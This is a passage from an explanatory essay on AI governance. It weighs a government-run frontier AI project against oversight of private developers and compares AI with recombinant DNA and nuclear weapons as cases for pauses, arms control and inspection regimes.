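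She admits that nobody yet knows how to write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so the project would probably have to pause. China would continue in the meantime, and the project's board would face enormous pressure to accept a weaker safety case. Presidents would presumably nominate the board's members, as they do for the nuclear safety board, and a President who wanted to move quickly could choose people who agreed with the schedule. Senate confirmation and limits on how many members could belong to one party would help somewhat.

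### Secrecy, power and racing

If a government project classified its research, outside scientists would lose access to much of the evidence, and employees would risk prosecution if they took a warning to a newspaper. Congress could cut the budget, but only a few members might know enough to use that power. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Pentagon's inspector general already sends Congress regular reports that later become public, with sensitive parts removed. The public versions of reports on a project this secret might omit most of the important parts.

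A centralized project would also give one government control of a technology it could use against its opponents. Hadshar and Davidson think centralization is probably harmful on balance for this reason, though they are very uncertain. *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay against concentrated power, concedes that separate developers may find it harder to maintain high safety standards together. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes calls for central control as an old reflex that accompanies every major technology. They may be a reflex, but people also called for central control of atomic weapons, and few now regret that the government kept those weapons under its control.

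A single project would formally end the race between American companies. Hadshar and Davidson reply that teams within it might still race, that regulation could slow separate companies too, and that competitors have a useful incentive to examine each other's systems. The effect on China is even less certain. A faster American project might gain a long enough lead to slow down without losing it, or it might frighten China into speeding up.

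Two proposals would share control among countries. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) favors a project led by the United States with its allies. According to the paper, this would be less secure than a national project but more secure than a company, and less threatening to other states. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes giving an international project a monopoly, which would prevent the leading country from sliding into dictatorship. Countries outside the project would also benefit, so they would have less reason to steal the weights or start a rival project. Both plans deal with concentrated power better than a purely American project would, but the agreements they need could take longer to negotiate than the technology takes to develop.

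Any version of a government project would fix the financing and restore the power the government once had as a customer. It would also make the government the developer, and therefore a poor judge of whether development should stop. Before choosing such a project, Congress would need to put the board, the auditors and the power to stop training outside the project's chain of command. Congress could set up nearly all of these checks for private developers without taking ownership of them.

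### The dispute over historical analogies

Vermeer chose his four historical cases partly because people were already using them to argue for particular AI policies. He thinks the right comparison depends on how AI develops, and that genetic engineering is the better one if dangerous models become cheap to build. In 1975, after a voluntary pause that researchers had generally observed, about 140 scientists, lawyers, journalists and officials met at Asilomar, California, and agreed on restrictions for experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. But in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited babies despite similar warnings. By then the field was larger and had more money in it, and the disputes were about ethics as well as laboratory safety. AI looks more like the later case. In 2023 an open letter called for a pause in AI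 development, and even many of the people who signed it ignored it.

Koonin and Ferguson both compare AI with nuclear weapons. Koonin thinks the comparison fails on the most important point, because inspectors could not verify compliance with an AI treaty. Ferguson calls the comparison imperfect but uses it to argue for arms control between the United States and China, including limits on the spread of models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject such arms control outright in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*.

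They also disagree about the American lead. Koonin wants to preserve it, because he trusts companies under democratic law more than the alternatives. Ferguson compares it to the American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949 and fears that the lead could provoke China into acting against Taiwan. There may also be less time for talks now, because the atomic monopoly lasted four years and Anthropic expected others to match Mythos within 6 to 18 months.

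Ferguson wants a binding agreement among companies to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public. Koonin thinks such restraint is politically unsustainable because so many people, from cancer doctors to farmers, benefit from AI. Limiting nuclear weapons did not require ordinary people to give up comparable benefits. But the public can turn against a useful technology after a disaster, which makes Koonin's view less certain. Ferguson's figures show that nuclear power's share of the world's electricity fell from 15.5 percent in 1996 to 8.6 percent in 2022, partly, he thinks, because politicians overreacted to a few accidents.

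Koonin and Ferguson agree more on domestic oversight. Koonin would require frontier developers to keep detailed records of their models' abilities, safety tests and incidents, and open them to a government body that could demand fixes. Ferguson quotes the political economist Andy Hall's list of what has made American regulation work: independent experts, consequences for staying out, broad participation, and support from regulators, insurers or courts. The nuclear industry's inspection body, INPO, had all four, even though private utilities owned the reactors and sold most of their power to private customers.

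Koonin warns that a developer who disliked such supervision could move abroad or publish its weights. Moving would be difficult for a company that trains the largest models, because about three-quarters of the world's computing power is in the United States. Publishing the weights would be much easier, so a law on inspections would also need a rule about publication.
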